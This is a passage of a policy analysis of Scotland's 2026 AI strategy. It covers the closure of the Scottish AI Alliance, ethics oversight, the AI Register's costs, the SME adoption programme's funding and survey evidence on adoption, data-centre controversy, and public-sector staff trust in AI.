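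The claim that ethics runs through every layer is too strong, though a third of the actions deal with ethics, which is a substantial share. The government had also argued for ethics partly on commercial grounds in 2021. The bigger difference is that the ethical actions are aimed mostly at the public and public bodies, while businesses get help to grow.

In one exchange with the committee, Johnson and the other members wanted a "robust, responsible, and ethical framework", with stakeholders "required to demonstrate how they have embraced and embedded" it. Requiring them to demonstrate this is the demanding part, since a company can easily endorse principles without changing anything.

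Lochhead replied that an ethical framework for public-sector organisations, due in 2026, would be a library of tools suited to each body's needs. Councils would have their own policies by 2028, and the Register would remain compulsory for the public sector. Other sectors could treat these measures as best practice and would be "encouraged to draw on these resources". He did not say that anyone outside the public sector would have to demonstrate anything.

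This is partly because Scottish ministers cannot regulate AI companies in general. But they do control grants and public contracts. They could, for example, require a firm that takes money from the AI adoption programme to show how it checks its systems for bias. The strategy promises only that everything under the AI Scotland banner will "reflect" a commitment to ethical AI. Elsewhere in his reply, Lochhead mentioned a national procurement framework for "responsible AI", which might put real obligations on suppliers. This was the closest he came to what the committee had asked for, though he did not present the framework as a response to its request.

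The committee had not pressed very hard either. The ethical framework was one of 17 points in the exchange, most of them about faster adoption, skills, data or growth. The offer was attractive enough to businesses. The chief executive of The National Robotarium, a robotics centre, had called the original plan a "clear commitment" in *Our response to the 2025-2026 Scottish Programme for Government* (2025). By August 2026, CIAT, the professional body for architectural technologists, was suggesting in *AI support for SMEs in Scotland* (2026) that its members look into the adoption programme.

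### What became of the Alliance

The Alliance closed along with the 2021 strategy. In September 2025, Futurescot still listed it with The Data Lab and the enterprise agencies among the organisations delivering AI Scotland's first programme. Six months later, the new strategy credited the 2021 strategy with laying the groundwork but did not mention the Alliance.

The Data Lab now describes the Alliance in the past tense and directs visitors to the AI Scotland website. It says that "activity will transition" to support the new strategy, but does not specify which activity. The Data Lab employed most of the Alliance's staff and is a partner in AI Scotland, so some of their experience may well have carried over. In their closing statement, Steph Wright and Jeremy Darot thanked the team but did not say where its members were going.

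The Data Lab's case study of the Scottish AI Alliance, dated 10 April 2026, describes the Alliance's Living with AI course as still running at partner organisations and its Playbook as still offering guidance. It does not name anyone who will keep them up to date. The new strategy includes the Register but not the Playbook. Ministers instead promised a standard "AI readiness tool" for small firms, social enterprises and public bodies, while The Data Lab is developing an "AI Adoption Framework". Both sound much like the Playbook's six-stage guide.

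Something similar happened to the Public Sector AI Task Force, the forum for officials, which had 250 members by the end. When the committee asked for a national forum where public bodies could share good practice, Lochhead pointed to a planned working group and an existing network for people who work with data, but did not mention the Task Force.

The Expert Advisory Board takes over responsibility for the values. According to the Scottish Government, it will advise AI Scotland and make sure that its programmes uphold a "trusted, ethical, inclusive and values-led approach". It will also evaluate the programme's work. This gives the board a clearer duty to scrutinise than the Alliance's Leadership Group had, but some of the old overlap remains because the AI champions will both report to the board and sit on it. Other members will include business leaders and technical experts, but the strategy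 reserves no place for a union, a charity or a member of the public.

AI Scotland may change form. In the first year, the board will advise on a business case for its long-term structure. The options include a non-profit company and a "cluster management organisation", a body that helps firms in one industry grow together. If ministers choose the latter, an organisation whose main purpose is to promote the AI industry would inherit the Alliance's task of making sure AI in Scotland is ethical.

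## What was paid for and what has been delivered

The Scottish AI Alliance's five-year report lists what the Alliance did but not what it cost. The government's freedom of information replies do not give a total either. In November 2025 someone asked for a long list of information about AI in government, including total public spending on "any AI systems, services or strategies". The Scottish Government refused that part because searching all its records would have cost more than the legal limit of £600. The request was so broad that the refusal proves little, and officials suggested a narrower one. The Data Lab's accounts or the Scottish budget may contain the figure.

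Officials have answered similar but simpler questions. In January 2026 they released a table of yearly grants to Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers use public-sector data. The Scottish Government's *Research Data Scotland funding query* (2026) puts the total at £15.7 million from 2021-22 to 2025-26, almost exactly the period of the 2021 strategy.

In its 2024 reply about the Scottish AI Register, the Scottish Government gave £236,989 for the CivTech challenge, which covered the design and first version, and £97,320 for the contract to run and develop the site up to then. The total is about £334,000, or roughly £15,000 for each of the 22 entries of March 2025. Most of the money went on building a platform that could hold far more entries, so the cost per entry would fall quickly if public bodies registered their systems as ministers require.

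Without the Alliance's total cost, readers cannot judge whether it was good value. An online course with 1,500 learners looks cheap at £50,000 but expensive at £500,000. Readers also cannot use budgets to test Steph Wright and Jeremy Darot's statement that priorities had changed. If the Alliance cost £300,000 a year, ministers now spend six times as much on business adoption as they did on the body in charge of trustworthy AI, but if it cost £1.5 million, the two sums are close.

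### The AI adoption programme

Ministers have been more open about the money for the AI adoption programme. Lochhead launched the programme in September 2025, and Ben Macpherson, the minister for innovation, technology and tertiary education, announced its second year on 19 August 2026. The table draws on The Data Lab's *Embracing the economic potential of AI in Scotland* (2025) for the first year and the Scottish Government's *Supporting businesses to harness AI* for the second.

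| | First year (from September 2025) | Second year (from August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Nearly £1 million | £1.8 million |
| Support for firms | Consultancy, grants, courses, data science advice | Mentoring, workshops, grants |
| Who delivers it | The three enterprise agencies, The Data Lab, the Scottish AI Alliance | The three enterprise agencies, The Data Lab, Business Gateway |

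Business Gateway is a public advice service for small firms. The Alliance had closed by the second year, so it is not on the list, but none of the remaining partners works mainly on ethics. Macpherson did say that firms should adopt AI "safely and in line with Fair Work principles", the government's standards for how employers treat staff. In Highlands and Islands Enterprise's *Supporting businesses to harness AI* (2026), Theresa Swayne, who leads the agency's digital economy team, promised help with "the opportunities and risks".

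Firms that are new to AI can take a course, while those with a particular idea can get a mentor, a consultant or a grant to test it. The Data Lab's *New funding to help Scottish SMEs turn AI potential into practical business* (2026) describes free project support in which its technical team works with a firm to decide what is feasible and worth paying for.

The 2026 strategy has the most detailed figures for the first year. More than 500 small and medium-sized firms had "engaged" with the programme, and over 120 senior leaders had joined leadership training. Over 80 firms had identified and planned a first use for AI, and over 160 had received hands-on help, mentoring or money to explore an idea. These groups presumably overlap.

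The £1 million works out at about £2,000 per firm if divided among 500 firms, or about £6,000 if divided among 160. A firm that only went to a roadshow will have cost much less than £2,000, and hands-on help for other firms will have taken most of the budget. Even £6,000 is a small sum for changing how a business works, though it may be enough to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Five months later, the government put the number of businesses helped in the first year at more than 1,000, which would bring the average down to about £1,000. It gave no dates and did not define help. The later count may include firms that joined after officials compiled the figures for the strategy. Officials may also have added up each partner's own client count, in which case a firm that went to both Scottish Enterprise and The Data Lab would appear twice. The Data Lab alone reported reaching more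 than 375 organisations. The March figures are safer to use because they at least separate firms that took part in something from firms that received substantial help.

The evidence of results consists of case studies. EGG Lighting, a manufacturer that took part, cut the time its marketing staff spend preparing material by around 60% and avoided an estimated £40,000 to £60,000 in costs. The programme could plausibly pay for itself. If 20 firms, one in eight of those that got hands-on help, each saved £50,000, the savings would match the first-year budget. But the government picked EGG Lighting as a success, and the strategy does not give the number of firms that made savings.

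"Adoption" also covers a wide range of projects. The Data Lab supplied the Inverness housebuilder Makar with sensors and a dashboard to monitor a prototype home. The chief executive called the result "phenomenal", but The Data Lab's description of the project is at least as much about collecting data as about AI.

### Are more firms using AI?

The best baseline is the Business Insights and Conditions Survey (BICS), which measures the share of firms in Scotland with ten or more staff that use any of a list of AI technologies. The Scottish Government's *BICS weighted Scotland estimates* (2025) put that share at 26.7% in September 2025, the month the programme began. Johnson quoted the December 2024 figure in his letter to Lochhead. The March and June 2025 figures come from those months' editions of the estimates, and the later ones come from the Scottish Government's *Business Insights and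 Conditions in Scotland (wave 147)* (2026), wave 153 and wave 159.

| Month | Firms using some form of AI |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17.6% |
| March 2025 | 20.5% |
| June 2025 | 25.5% |
| September 2025 (programme begins) | 26.7% |
| December 2025 | 30.7% |
| March 2026 | 30.2% |
| June 2026 | 34.8% |

AI use rose by 9.1 percentage points in the nine months before the launch and by 8.1 points in the nine months after it. These figures do not show that the programme sped up adoption, so ministers cannot credit it with the rise. This does not mean the programme failed, since 160 firms are too few to affect a national survey, and BICS leaves out the very small businesses that may have needed the most help.

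Counts of participants cannot show whether the programme increased adoption. Firms that sign up for an AI programme are probably keener on AI than most, and some would have adopted it anyway. To measure the effect, the government would need to follow similar firms that did not take part, or at least ask participants a year later what they use and what it has changed. The strategy's definition of success makes this harder. Ministers wrote that adoption is successful when leaders have thought through what AI means for their company and how to support their staff, even if the company does not use AI throughout its business. That is a sensible aim, but BICS does not measure it.

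The strategy also seems to misdate part of its baseline. It states that 61.9% of small and medium-sized firms were not using AI in March 2025, but its endnote cites the December 2025 survey. The date matters because AI use among all firms in the survey rose by about half between those two months.

Surveys that ask different questions also produce very different results. The Fraser of Allander Institute's *Almost two-thirds of Scottish businesses now using AI* reports that 64% of firms had used AI in the previous three months, up from about half in the previous quarter. The institute, an economics research centre at the University of Strathclyde, surveyed over 300 firms in June 2026, the same month that BICS found 34.8%. A firm could answer yes to the institute's question if a manager had tried a chatbot once, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone who wants to show progress by 2031 will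 have to use the same survey throughout.

Neither survey's headline figure measures productivity, the programme's stated purpose. In the March 2026 BICS results, 6.2% of firms that used AI, or were unsure whether they did, said it had reduced their overall headcount, up from 4.5% in December. A smaller workforce may mean higher productivity, but it is also the effect that worries unions most.

### One year's money at a time

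Two of the committee's witnesses, Sarah Ronald of Nile and Peter Proud of Forrit, described the £1 million in grant funding as "nothing". Both run technology businesses that might gain from higher spending. Proud also objected to single-year budgets. He gave the example of a "data lake", a single store for data from many public bodies, which takes several years to build and needs protected money throughout. Advice for small firms is a much smaller undertaking, but single-year budgets cause problems there too, because an agency that does not know next year's budget will find it hard to keep skilled advisers.

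The committee agreed that "modest short-term funding" would not support the change ministers wanted and called for sustained investment over several years. It accepted that this is difficult because of how the Scottish Government receives its budget.

Lochhead offered no money in his reply. He pointed to the business case for AI Scotland and wrote that "it is to be expected" that it would assess funding models, including multi-year ones. The government is to publish the business case by March 2027, when the first of the strategy's five years will be over. The £1.8 million that followed in August was 80% more than the previous year's funding, but it covered only one more year.

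The Scottish Government attached no budget to the strategy's ten first-year actions. The large sums in the strategy come mostly from private sources or the UK Government. They include £15 billion for a planned AI industrial park in North Ayrshire and £750 million for a national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh.

The £23 billion forecast, which assumes enough investment, therefore seems unconnected to the spending. When The Data Lab announced the adoption programme in 2025, it cited research for Scottish Enterprise that estimated the potential gain from AI at £2.74 billion to £19.33 billion by 2035. Six months later, ministers used the £23 billion figure without mentioning that range, which it exceeds. The estimates may rest on different assumptions, but the lowest is about an eighth of the one ministers chose.

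### Ministers and actions since the election

Responsibility for AI moved to new ministers after the election of May 2026. Lochhead had handled it as minister for business and employment. Macpherson, who announced the new money for the adoption programme, is now responsible for technology, colleges and universities. Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, who entered parliament in May, is in charge of guidance on AI data centres. *'We need to take the public with us on AI'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Goodlad admitted she had never expected to be the minister "having to wrap my arms around" it.

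The ten actions are due by the end of March 2027, and ministers did not promise a progress report before then. For now, the evidence comes from announcements and speeches, which show clear activity on three of the ten.

The adoption programme (action 5) is running again with more money. The other half of action 5, the AI Leadership Academy, is harder to trace. The Data Lab made leadership training "a key focus" of the second year and offers it to senior managers, but did not mention an academy in its announcement. The training may be the academy under another name, or a separate course.

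AI Scotland (action 1) has a website, and the adoption programme uses its name. Readers may disagree about whether that makes it a "flagship". The Expert Advisory Board will need to be working well before March if its advice is to influence the business case.

The promotion of data centres (action 9) has met opposition. Developers have proposed more than 20 large facilities across Scotland. According to *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026), one at Auchtertool in Fife would, at full capacity, use about 7.7% as much electricity as Scotland generated in 2024. In August ministers required councils to notify them of any proposed data centre above 50 megawatts. In November Goodlad referred to a recent protest by 6,000 people in Edinburgh and said the government should take its time to "get it right". Ministers are now promoting data centres while writing guidance for them and trying to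 calm the public.

The status of the other seven is unclear: the AI Industry Champions and their board, the public engagement programme, the health and care framework, the Future Jobs Panel, the scale-up accelerator, the innovation programme for public services, and the data matchmaking pilot. The government did not mention them in its August announcement, but that was about support for businesses, and work on them may well be under way.

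The engagement programme looks the most urgent. Goodlad called the public "rightfully concerned" and said government has to "meet people where they are". She also blamed misinformation and often spoke of the need to communicate AI's benefits. The strategy's action is to listen to concerns and develop solutions, which is different from communicating benefits. O'Sullivan's report of the speech does not mention the programme.

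### Use without much trust

The 2024 review suggested measuring public trust in AI regularly. The closest equivalent in late 2026 was a survey by the trade publication Futurescot, which covered staff instead of the public. The 63-question survey covered 130 people working in government, councils, the NHS, emergency services, education and charities. They rated their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 10 on average. Responses were split, with 44% giving a score of four or below and 42% giving six or above. Only nine people chose eight or higher.

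Three-quarters of respondents use the AI tools their organisation has approved, and 52% do so at least weekly. Their most common worry, shared by 89%, is that AI generates false information. Almost three-quarters are not confident that current regulation can manage the technology responsibly. Twenty people have approved tools but choose not to use them, and their average trust score is 1.7.

The sample is a weak basis for claims about the whole public sector, which employs nearly 600,000 people. Even a random sample of 130 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this one was probably not random. Futurescot's *Scotland's public sector asked* announced the survey, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. No earlier survey of the same kind exists, so the results cannot show whether trust has risen or fallen since 2021.

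Some of the answers are still useful because they describe what people do. Of the 98 who use approved tools, 94 use Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into software that many public bodies already have. Of all respondents, 21% use personal, unapproved AI tools for work at least occasionally, including almost one in five of those who called their organisation's rules clear. Much of this use would not appear in the Register, because the exemption for centrally delivered AI may well cover Copilot, and a public body cannot register a personal chatbot account that it does not know its staff are using.
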